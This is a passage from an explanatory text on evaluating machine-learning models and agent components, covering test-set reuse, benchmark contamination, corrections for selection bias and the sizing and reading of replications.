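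A test set can stop counting as untouched even if the training data contains none of its exact items. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a study of small models that choose among fixed answers, used development tests from sources closely related to the private tests. A new training recipe then added more sources of that kind. Every released model scored 5.6 to 7.1 points higher on the development tests than on the private tests, and the development scores ranked two training recipes in the wrong order.

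### Why a test set is used up

Suppose the failure list gains two points on the 800 tasks and the result is inconclusive. The developers read some of the failed runs, reword the list and test it again on the same tasks. The new wording is a post-hoc choice, so the 800 tasks are now a selection set. Looking only at the total score would leak less information, but the score would still influence which wording the developers kept. The first result remains valid because the original list did not depend on those tasks.

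*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) follows this rule strictly. It tests whether a language model's internal state, just before it answers, contains information about a path the model did not choose. The model reads the rules of a small invented maze and picks action A or B. A probe, a small model trained to read the larger one's internal state, then tries to identify a point on the other path.

Sion generated a development set and a locked test set, each with 4,800 mazes in 300 families. The 16 mazes in a family were variants of one another, and no family appeared in both sets. After freezing the probe, Sion opened the test set once. The probe was right about both mazes in only 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, but it clearly beat only one.

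Sion then declared the test set "consumed" and ruled out using it to select new methods. Sion returned to the development data to look for an explanation, and all the new comparisons there were exploratory. The search exposed a flaw in the task. Only two points lay at the relevant depth, so a probe could recognize the chosen one and find the other by elimination. Sion redesigned the task and generated new mazes, on which the probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). That result is also exploratory. Sion did not build a new locked test because one with about 600 families would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting such a small effect.

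Retiring a test set is easy when a program can generate more mazes, but hard when the set consists of 800 carefully checked programming tasks. Researchers have therefore also looked for algorithms that make reuse safer.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, reserve random seeds instead of items. They trained small language models that learned a grammatical rule, such as using "she" after a girl's name, and in some cases stopped following it later in training. They used three seeds per setup for exploration and reserved three more for replication before training with them. They then trained 18 models with the reserved seeds without looking at the results. A frozen program is to test two registered predictions on those models exactly once. They also forbid adding seeds after seeing the outcome of a test.

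These reserved seeds protect against lucky training runs but not against luck in the choice of texts or rules. For example, one idea awaiting the replication is that a rule survives if the training text contains more word pairs that support it than oppose it. Li and Sreedhar noticed this pattern after two predictions based on another way of counting had failed. The reserved models learned from the same texts, so the word counts are the same. If the pattern fits the old results by coincidence, it will probably fit the new ones too. Testing the idea on other texts or rules would be more demanding.

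### Image benchmarks rebuilt from scratch

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about a decade, often checking them directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published that year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

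They divided the fall into three parts. Let A_S and A_S′ be a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and let A_D and A_D′ be its accuracy over endless supplies of images of each kind. Then

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

The adaptivity gap, A_S − A_D, is the inflation from fitting models to the old test images. The distribution gap, A_D − A_D′, arises if the new images are harder or otherwise different. The rest is sampling error, about one point at most for 10,000 images.

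If one model scores lower on a new test, the cause could be adaptivity or harder images, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Newer models came from more tuning on the old images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more accuracy than older models on the new images, but they lost less. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking hardly changed. This is good evidence against inflation that grew with every round of tuning, but Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out an equal amount of inflation in every model.

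The order did change among close competitors. The top model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the fourth-place model came first. Those two models were 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

Most of the fall in ImageNet accuracy seems to have come from how the new test set was built. To match the difficulty of the old images, Recht and colleagues asked about ten crowd workers whether each image fitted its label, then chose new images with similar levels of agreement. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that this matching was biased because the new images came from a pool in which workers generally agreed less with the labels. A high measured agreement for an image from that pool was therefore more likely to be due to luck, through the same regression to the mean that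 affects components selected in an ablation.

Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again with 40 workers per image and found 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference reduced the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The remainder may reflect overfitting, other differences between the images, or both. Researchers who build a new set for an ablation can make the same mistake if they match its difficulty to the old set's using a noisy measure, such as whether one run of the baseline solved each task.

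### Competitions and school mathematics

Most Kaggle competitions randomly split one pool of items into public and private test sets, which avoids the difficulty of building a new set to match an old one. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, private accuracy rose almost in step with public accuracy. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the two usually differed by less than about one percentage point.

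The exceptions mostly had tiny test sets or non-random splits. One contest had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and another had 90 public test items. The ordinary competitions also showed some overfitting, since gaps between the public and private scores were often larger than a simple model of chance predicted, especially among the top submissions.

Developers running ablations often have fewer items than these competitions, and they see far more than a single score because they can read every task and transcript. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines a milder form of the problem, in which users rank models by several weightings of their scores. Many more submissions can then come first under at least one weighting, which gives developers more feedback about the test data.

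Contamination became a greater concern with language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 new problems that matched GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, in style, number of steps and size of answers. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was probably no harder.

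Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test, which suggests they had partly memorized it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Unlike the drops on ImageNet, these varied widely between model families, so contamination could distort a comparison between two families. An ablation avoids that particular problem if both versions use the same model.

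### Language models and coding agents now

More recent studies have also found stable rankings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when they used newly written items instead of paraphrases. The method could detect cheating. When the researchers added models deliberately trained on the GSM8K test, one fell 17 places after paraphrasing. But the public models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

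*GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental skills, reports a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private results for 47 model configurations. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, found that public and private scores generally moved together, though with considerable variation.

The evidence for agents is less reassuring. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes an industrial agent competition in which an entry that repeatedly reviewed and rewrote its work scored 18 points lower on the private test than on the public one. Another entry, with instructions against making things up, lost 26 points. A third, with fallback strategies, rose from 45.45 to 63.64 and would have overtaken several entries that had scored 18 points higher on the public test. Those two scores match 5 and 7 successes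 out of 11, so the rise may amount to only two tasks. Each result also comes from a whole entry rather than from an ablation.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that could reject correct solutions. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

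*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, repairs that benchmark. The agents tested on it solve between 87.2% and 99.4% of the tasks, and between 52.9% and 98.0% of a harder subset. A new component can add at most 0.6 points to the score of an agent that already solves 99.4%. Tasks that the agent always solves dilute an ablation effect just as memorized or impossible tasks do, so even a clean benchmark can be useless for testing a component.

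To limit contamination, other projects keep adding tasks by automatically collecting recent software issues. *ChainSWE* (2026) lists SWE-bench Live, SWE-rebench and SWE-rebench-v2 as examples. For the failure list, the developers could draw their 800 tasks from issues reported after the model's training cutoff. They would still need to check that the tests work and that the agent neither solves nor fails nearly all the tasks.

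### From whole models to one component

Lower absolute scores on a new test do not necessarily change an ablation's result. If the agent scores 11 points lower both with and without the failure list, the effect of the list is the same. On the new ImageNet test, differences between models even grew slightly. A replication should therefore compare the new gain with the original gain rather than compare absolute scores.

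Stable rankings of models are less relevant to ablations. The models on a leaderboard have usually all had some tuning, so much of the inflation in their scores may cancel out when they are compared. Less of it cancels when an ablation compares a tuned component with an untuned baseline, so new data will tend to lower the tuned version's score more.

Rank correlations are also too coarse to detect small errors. In a simulation by Xiao and Cheng, contamination had to give some models an advantage of about 16 points before the correlation fell below 0.97. Suppose that the true accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each score on each test has an independent error of 1.5 points. The correlation between the two tests will be about 0.98, yet a model that is truly one point better than another will still score lower on the new test about a third of the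 time. Such reversals are less common between two versions of the same agent, because they share many of their errors, but the correlation doesn't measure how much less common.

Kooklan's study of one Kaggle entry, which measured muscles in ultrasound images, provides rare direct evidence about small changes. It includes 65 comparisons in which only one thing changed. The public score covered 103 images and the private score 206. Late in the contest, Kooklan had used the public score to tune small corrections. Of the 20 such corrections analyzed, only nine had an effect in the same direction on the private images, about as many as expected by chance. Most of their public effects had been smaller than the noise, which was about 0.005 to 0.008 on the contest's error scale. Correcting the shape of the pixels had a larger effect. Without that correction, the error rose by 0.029 on the public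 images and 0.037 on the private ones.

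## Can a statistical correction replace fresh data?

Fresh tasks are expensive, and an alternative is to estimate how much of a component's measured gain is luck and subtract it. Statisticians have developed several ways to do this, which can work well if the developers kept a record of every candidate and picked one by its score. These methods fail if the developers thought of the component while reading failures on the benchmark, because the scores don't show what else they might have built.

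### Raising the bar for each test

A test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of declaring a useless component significant. If the developers test ten useless memory notes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each note must pass at the 0.5% level. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

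In the earlier example of ten notes and 200 tasks, each gain has a standard error of 3.2 points. The Bonferroni correction raises the gain needed for significance from 6.2 points to 8.9, while the winner's measured gain averages only 4.6. A winner with that average gain has a corrected interval of 4.6 ± 8.9, or −4.3 to 13.5 points. This interval is valid whichever note wins, because all ten intervals contain their true effects in at least 95% of cases. But it is still centered on the inflated 4.6, because Bonferroni widens the interval enough to allow for the bias without estimating the bias.

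The correction also depends on researchers honestly reporting how many tests they ran. Anderson and Magruder (2017), in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, a paper on field experiments in economics, give an example with 100 tests, where an effect must reach 3.49 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. Researchers who disclose every test therefore face a higher threshold for reporting a discovery than those who mention only a few.

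### Shrinking the winner's effect

Shrinkage does estimate the bias. It moves each measured effect toward the average of all the candidates, keeping only the real share h² of its distance from that average:

shrunken effect = average + h² × (measured effect − average)

The developers estimate s² by subtracting the candidates' own noise variance, e_own², from the variance of the measured effects, σ². They then use this to estimate h² = s²/σ².

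In the ten-note example, the average is zero and h² is 4/9, so a measured gain of 4.62 points shrinks to 2.05, which is the winner's expected true gain. If the true effects and the noise are normal and the developers know their variances, the shrunken effects have no selection bias, whichever note they pick.

But with few candidates, the developers know h² only roughly. If their estimate of σ is a quarter too low, a typical error with ten notes, h² is 0.01 and the shrunken gain is almost zero. If it is a quarter too high, h² is 0.64 and the shrunken gain is 3.0 points.

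The candidates must also be of the same kind. In the simulated leaderboard of 173 systems described earlier, Xu and colleagues found that a form of shrinkage removed only about 22% of the inflation in the winner's score. This is probably because the systems differed greatly in ability, so the calculation treated most of the spread in scores as real, even though the top few systems were nearly equal. Shrinkage is better suited to ten versions of one note than to a whole leaderboard.

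### Intervals for the selected candidate

Bonferroni protects against errors in all ten notes, including any that had no real chance of winning. The zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian introduced, concentrates the protection on plausible winners. It tests possible sets of true effects, one set at a time:

1. Suppose a true effect for every candidate, and calculate how far each candidate trails the best.
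2. Put a range around each supposed effect. It extends on both sides by a radius r or by half the candidate's distance behind the best, whichever is larger.
3. Find the smallest r for which all the measured effects would fall inside their ranges at least 95% of the time.
4. Keep the supposed set if the actual measurements fall inside the ranges.

The winner's interval runs from its lowest to its highest effect across the sets kept. Candidates far behind the winner have ranges so wide that their measurements almost never fall outside them, which leaves nearly the whole 5% error allowance for the winner and its close competitors. If one candidate is far ahead, the result approaches an ordinary confidence interval. Zrnic and Fithian proved that it is enough to check one worst-case set for each possible value of the winner's effect, since trying every possible set would be impossible. The method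 requires a bound on the probability of large errors, but the errors need not be normal or independent.

It would not help much with the ten notes. A note is excluded only if its supposed effect is more than 2r, or nearly 18 points, below the best, and the notes differ by only a few points. Without information about how the errors are related, the interval would be the same as Bonferroni's. If eight of the notes were far below the other two, the margin would fall from 8.9 points toward 7.1, the Bonferroni margin for two notes.

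Another approach considers only the datasets on which the winning candidate would have won, where its score tends to be too high, and adjusts the interval accordingly. When several candidates are close, these intervals can be enormous, and their expected length is infinite. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) developed a hybrid that limits their length. As Zrnic and Fithian describe it, the hybrid first calculates simultaneous intervals for all the candidates, then conditions on both the candidate's win and its first interval being correct. Users have to divide the permitted error rate between the two stages, and the errors in the scores must be normal with a known or estimable covariance.

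In simulations of business experiments, Berman and colleagues found that the hybrid's intervals were wider than necessary. To predict how the chosen treatment will perform, they recommend cross-fitting when the treatments are equal or differ moderately. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to choose a treatment and another to measure its performance, then swaps the parts and averages the results. But when two treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate did best.

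Berman and colleagues also warn that corrections tend to make an estimate more variable. The corrected result may be too imprecise for a team to tell whether a new component beats a well-tested default.

### Estimating the worth of a selection rule

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, present SIREN, a method for reporting results after a search over prompts or other settings. Unlike select-then-confirm, it plays no part in the search. It begins once the search is over:

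1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search retained.
2. Take a separate pool of items that the search did not use, and randomly split it into two halves. Do this ten times.
3. In each split, score every candidate on the first half and convert the scores into weights, so that better candidates get more weight.
4. Score every candidate on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Average the results of the ten splits.

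SIREN computes its confidence interval with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by reusing the observed data. It first estimates how much each item influenced the result through both the weights and the final scores. It then randomly reweights the items 2,000 times and measures how much the result varies, without repeating the search.

SIREN estimates the performance of a rule that picks a candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities, rather than the performance of the single winning candidate. In the main experiments, scores ran from 0 to 1 and each weight was proportional to the exponential of the score, so a candidate that scored 0.1 higher than another received only about 10% more weight. The estimate was therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist.

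Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 language models, two search methods and four budgets. Across the four combinations of subject and search method, the best candidate's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the value of SIREN's rule. SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of that value on average.

That comparison favors SIREN, because a shortlist's best candidate is usually better than its average one. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the true value of its own target. The average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods also gave the correct answer on whether tuning had improved on the default in 165 of 176 cases. Most of the original gap therefore came from the difference between two selection rules, and the winner's score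 was inflated by only about 0.2 points. The large pool of items probably helped, with 1,101 law questions alone.

The correction matters more when many equally good candidates are compared on fewer items. In a simulation with 50 such candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. An ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

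SIREN cannot replace fresh data, because it needs a pool of data that the search has not used, though it lets developers use that whole pool for both choosing and measuring. It also treats the completed search as fixed, so its interval does not show how much the result would vary if the developers ran the search again.

### Resampling the benchmark itself

RULER, the method behind the earlier leaderboard estimates from Xu and colleagues, requires no new tasks. It treats the benchmark's tasks as a stand-in for the larger population they came from, and draws small benchmarks from them:

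1. From the N tasks, draw m at random with replacement, where m is N to the power 0.9. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
2. Rank the systems on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, and subtract the result from the leader's score.

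An ordinary bootstrap would draw N tasks each time. It tends to underestimate the inflation because it treats the observed gaps between systems as real, although some of them are due to luck. In a smaller draw, the noise is larger relative to those gaps, so nearly equal systems have more similar chances of scoring highest.

Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards with known true scores. The table gives the errors for the first-place system, in percentage points. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square error, which includes bias and chance variation.

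| Correction | Average inflation left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| RULER | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splits into halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |

RULER removed about 85% of the average inflation but only about a fifth of the typical error. A correction can subtract only the average effect of luck, which may differ from how lucky the winner was on a particular benchmark.

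On SWE-bench Verified, RULER's adjustment of 0.9 points lowers the two leaders' score to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than the adjustment. Those seven may still reflect real progress, because luck probably inflated the previous record too, and some of the inflation cancels when the two are compared. But the typical rise was too small to be strong evidence of progress by itself.

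Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking systems on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winner again on the other half. Averaged over the benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the size of the winner's mean error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method did less well on a 50-task instruction-following test, where the error fell from 7.8 points to 3.2.

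Developers could use the same method on the ten memory notes by resampling the 200 tasks and ranking the notes by their gains. If one note were far ahead, the method might subtract too much. In a simulation of two systems ten points apart, it subtracted 0.18 points when the true inflation was about 0.01. Xu and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't account for contamination, selective reporting or systems that developers adapted to earlier results on the benchmark.

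### Limiting what each score reveals

The corrections above adjust a score after selection. Two methods from 2015 instead limit what developers learn from each test, so they can reuse the same held-out set many times.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give developers access to the held-out items only through a program. The developers explore a training set freely. To check a finding, they use the program to calculate the effect on both sets. If the two values roughly agree, the program returns the training value, and the developers learn only that the finding held up. If the values differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out value with random noise added and counts the query towards a fixed limit. It stops answering when the limit is reached. The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold, so that no single held-out item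 has much influence on what the developers see.

Suppose the threshold is three points and a new note gains six points on the training tasks. If it gains five on the held-out tasks, the program will probably return six. If it gains only one, the program will probably return a figure near one and reduce the budget. Developers can therefore check many ideas whose gains carry over to the held-out tasks while using little of the budget, but each discovery of overfitting leaves less of it for later checks.

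The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, is simpler. The leaderboard stores an entrant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, it shows the old score. This blocks the voting trick described earlier, in which someone combines random rules that scored slightly above 50%. Those small differences don't exceed the step, so the entrant can't tell which rules to keep.

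Both methods are hard to use for ablations because the threshold or step must be large enough to hide the noise. On 200 tasks, the standard error of a gain is 3.2 points, and a step of that size would usually hide the gain from a note that truly adds two points. Someone must also control every use of the held-out items. Developers who have read the transcripts of held-out runs have learned far more than either method would reveal.

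### When a correction makes better use of the data

A correction can be the better choice if fresh tasks are very hard to get and the developers have logged every candidate. Suppose they have 400 tasks, cannot get more, and wrote ten notes before seeing any results. They could use 200 tasks to choose a note and the other 200 to measure its gain. Or they could use all 400 for both and apply a correction that shrinks the chosen note's measured gain.

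With the same noise and true effects as in the ten-note example, choosing a note on all 400 tasks and shrinking its estimated effect gives a slightly better note and a more precise estimate than choosing on 200 tasks and measuring the winner on the other 200. The note chosen on 400 tasks truly adds 2.4 points on average, compared with 2.05 for the one chosen on 200. The shrunken estimate has a typical error of about 2.0 points if the developers know how much the notes' true effects vary, and somewhat more if they must estimate this from ten notes. Measuring the winner on 200 separate tasks gives a standard error of 3.2 points.

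Splitting the data does not always reduce statistical power so much. Anderson and Magruder studied designs in which researchers explore one part of the data, then register a short list of hypotheses to test on the rest. When all the hypotheses were equally plausible and interesting, the best design used only 15% of the data for exploration and tested even weak leads on the remainder. It produced 90% as many significant results as an ideal plan that had listed every hypothesis in advance. For hypotheses that differ in plausibility or interest, they recommend registering the most important ones beforehand and using about 35% of the data to look for others.

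### Components that leave no list

Most of these methods need either a complete list of candidates or control over every query. Anderson and Magruder note that even honest researchers may not remember all the tests they ran. Even a complete record of those tests would not be enough if someone invented the component after reading failure cases.

The developers of the coding agent tried two wordings of the failure list. A Bonferroni correction for two tests would raise the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.24. But if the agent had failed on different tasks, they might have built and tested a planning step or a code search tool instead. Nobody can write down all of these forking paths, so the developers don't know how many tests to correct for, and they have no rejected candidates to use in shrinkage or resampling.

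Even a complete log is not enough to correct the bias if the candidates were tailored to the tasks used to score them. For example, a language model might read the agent's failures on those tasks and write ten notes to fix them. Tailoring raises the average score of all ten notes, so shrinking the winner's score toward that average doesn't remove this part of the bias. RULER has the same weakness because it draws repeatedly from the same tasks, which can't show how the notes would do on tasks the model never read.

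A test on new tasks requires no record of the search. The 800 tasks in the sample plan did not influence the failure list, so the gain measured on them has no selection bias, no matter how many other ideas the developers considered and forgot.

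## How large must a replication be, and how should its result be read?

Even on new tasks, noise can hide a real gain or exaggerate a small one. Developers often plan a replication with just enough tasks to detect the gain they first measured. That measurement usually overestimates the true gain, so the replication is usually too small. Developers also need to decide in advance what counts as success, because the same result can pass one common criterion and fail another.

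### Planning for an inflated gain

The power of a test is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. When two versions of an agent attempt the same tasks, the noise formula that Hu and Tang use for paired comparisons leads to this estimate of the number of tasks needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / δ²

As before, δ is the true gain and q is the disagreement rate. A measured gain must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gain is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, the measured gain will reach the threshold 80% of the time.

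In the earlier example of ten memory notes tried on 200 tasks, the winner's measured gain averaged 4.62 points and its true gain 2.05, with q at 20%. The two figures call for very different replications:

- To detect 4.62 points: 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.0462² ≈ 735 tasks.
- To detect 2.05 points: 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.0205² ≈ 3,700 tasks.

The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so overestimating the gain by a factor of 2.25 leaves the replication with about a fifth of the tasks it needs. With 735 tasks, the standard error is 1.65 points, so a true gain of 2.05 points is 1.24 standard errors. The test would detect that gain about 24% of the time instead of the planned 80%. A replication on 200 new tasks would detect it about 9% of the time.

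Geneticists have the same problem when they follow up the strongest signals from a search. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) simulates a weak genetic effect for which a replication needed 1,170 people. Sample sizes calculated from the measured effect were about 222, and never more than 247.

*Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) points out that reusing the original sample size is risky even without selection bias. If a result just reached significance and the estimate is exactly right, a replication of the same size has a 50% chance of reaching significance again. The same paper proposes planning with predictive power, which averages the power over the plausible true effects instead of assuming one value.

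The winning note's measured gain was 4.62 points, and 2.05 points is only the average true gain for a note with that result. Under the example's assumptions, the true gain has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and there is roughly a 9% chance that the note doesn't help at all. A test on 3,700 tasks therefore has a predictive power of about 64%, and raising it to 80% would take about 15,000 tasks.

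Few teams could run a replication that large. It is more practical to plan around the smallest gain that would justify keeping the component, which was three points in the sample plan. Detecting a true gain of three points with 80% power takes about 1,700 tasks. The replication might well miss a gain of two points, but the developers have already decided that a gain that small would not justify keeping the note.

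### Pairing, and tasks that belong together

Without pairing, a replication would need many more tasks. If the agent solves about 55% of tasks and each version is tested on its own set, detecting a difference of 4.62 points takes about 1,800 tasks per version, or 3,600 in all, compared with 735 shared tasks. Developers who use a standard power calculator should check whether it assumes shared or separate tasks. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a quick formula for two separate proportions and a simulation mode in which users can set how often shared difficulty links the two models' results.

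The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten tasks from one software project share code and conventions, so a note that helps with one will probably help with others, and the ten together say less about the note than ten unrelated tasks would. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. For clusters of m tasks, the required number grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

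Here ρ is the correlation between the gains on two tasks from the same cluster. With ten tasks per project and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the required number of tasks rises from 3,700 to about 7,000.

Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit files in the programming language R, used 36 tasks with 13 repetitions each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so the 468 pairs carried only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs. The smallest difference in correctness that the main experiment could reliably detect ranged from 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

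Repeating runs helps most when chance variation between them causes most of the disagreement. In Renor's study of reminders, two runs of the unchanged agent disagreed on 19% of tasks, so extra runs of each task would have removed much of the noise, but they could not have shown whether the reminder helps on other kinds of task.

After the experiment, the analysis has to respect the same clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula from a 2024 paper by Miller. Applied to the paired differences dᵢ, with average d̄, it becomes

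SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks within the same cluster. If the gains in a project tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Another solution is to resample whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that have several paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a useless component will appear significant at the 5% level about 33% of the time.

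### Four ways to define success

Researchers define a successful replication in many ways. One recent project, which repeated 274 social science findings, used thirteen definitions. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined most of them and concluded that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information for a firm verdict by any method.

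The most common definition of a successful replication requires a significant effect in the same direction as the original. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* found at least one criterion based on significance in 65% of the replication projects it covered. For published findings, researchers usually require the original effect to be significant too. For an ablation, only the replication's significance matters, since selection has already invalidated the original test. The criterion is easy to apply, but *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) objects that the expected rate of agreement depends on the power of both studies. A real effect will often fail to reach significance if the replication is small.

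A second approach is to check whether the new gain falls inside a prediction interval, the range in which a replication should land 95% of the time if both studies measure the same effect. As *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015) explains, this interval allows for noise in both studies, while an ordinary confidence interval allows for noise in only one. With standard errors e₁ and e₂, it is

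original gain ± 1.96 × √(e₁² + e₂²)

The winning note gained 4.6 points with a standard error of 3.2. The prediction interval for the result of a replication on 3,700 tasks runs from −1.8 to 11.0 points. Because that interval includes zero, a useless note would usually pass a test that only requires the replication's result to fall inside it.

Developers can also require a minimum gain. The sample plan requires the measured gain to be significant and at least three points. This ties success to a practical decision, but a component whose true gain is exactly three points will fail about half the time, no matter how many tasks the developers use.

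The last criterion tests for the absence of a worthwhile effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, criticize projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication of "no effect". Small enough samples can produce that outcome even when an effect exists. They recommend alternatives such as an equivalence test, which passes only if the data rule out effects beyond a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of three points, the 90% confidence interval for the effect must lie entirely between −3 and 3.

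The next table applies the four criteria to possible replications of the winning note.

| Tasks | New gain (95% interval) | Positive and significant | Inside prediction interval | Significant and at least 3 points | Equivalent to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 735 | 2.1 (−1.1 to 5.3) | No | Yes | No | No |
| 735 | 3.5 (0.3 to 6.7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3,700 | 2.1 (0.7 to 3.5) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
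| 3,700 | 1.6 (0.2 to 3.0) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3,700 | 0.0 (−1.4 to 1.4) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A gain of 1.6 points on 3,700 tasks is both significant and equivalent to zero, which means the note almost certainly helps, but by less than the developers care about. The prediction interval contains all five results because the original measurement was so imprecise. If the original gain of 4.6 points had been measured on 2,000 tasks, the interval would start at 2.2 and exclude a significant gain of 2.1.

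*A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (Held, 2018) combines significance and effect size in one measure, the sceptical p-value. The calculation starts with a sceptic's belief that the effect is near zero, held just firmly enough to make the original result unconvincing. It then measures how strongly the replication contradicts that belief. *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) converts this measure into the smallest fraction of the original effect that the replication must show to count as a success.

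The sceptical p-value requires both studies to be fairly convincing on their own. The winning note's original p-value was 0.14, above the cutoff of 0.123 that van Aert and colleagues used for the sceptical p-value, so no replication could make it pass. The measure suits published findings presented as evidence in themselves, but it is less suitable for an exploratory ablation, which only has to supply an idea worth testing.

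*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Karim and Keon studied how language-model agents divide a budget of measurements, and registered six comparisons between prompts. One was significant after correction for six tests. In that comparison, giving DeepSeek V3.1 an explicit rule for its final choice raised the value of that choice by 0.070 (adjusted p = 0.0075). They then repeated the comparison with 120 new random seeds. Their plan allowed three verdicts: the result replicates, the direction holds without significance, or the result does not replicate.

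The new gain was 0.008, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.052. By the plan's standard, the direction held, but the gain was far from significant and lay almost exactly on the lower edge of the prediction interval. The data also ruled out a gain of 0.06, the smallest the study was designed to detect, so the effect was equivalent to zero within that margin. "The direction held" is therefore a generous summary, and Karim and Keon say the effect shrank to almost nothing.

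The average score with the rule was 7.736 both times. The score without it rose from 7.664 to 7.728, so the original gain probably came mostly from the baseline scoring low by chance. An ablation effect is the difference between two scores, so a baseline that scores low by chance inflates it as much as a chance high score with the component does.

### Why a real effect usually shrinks

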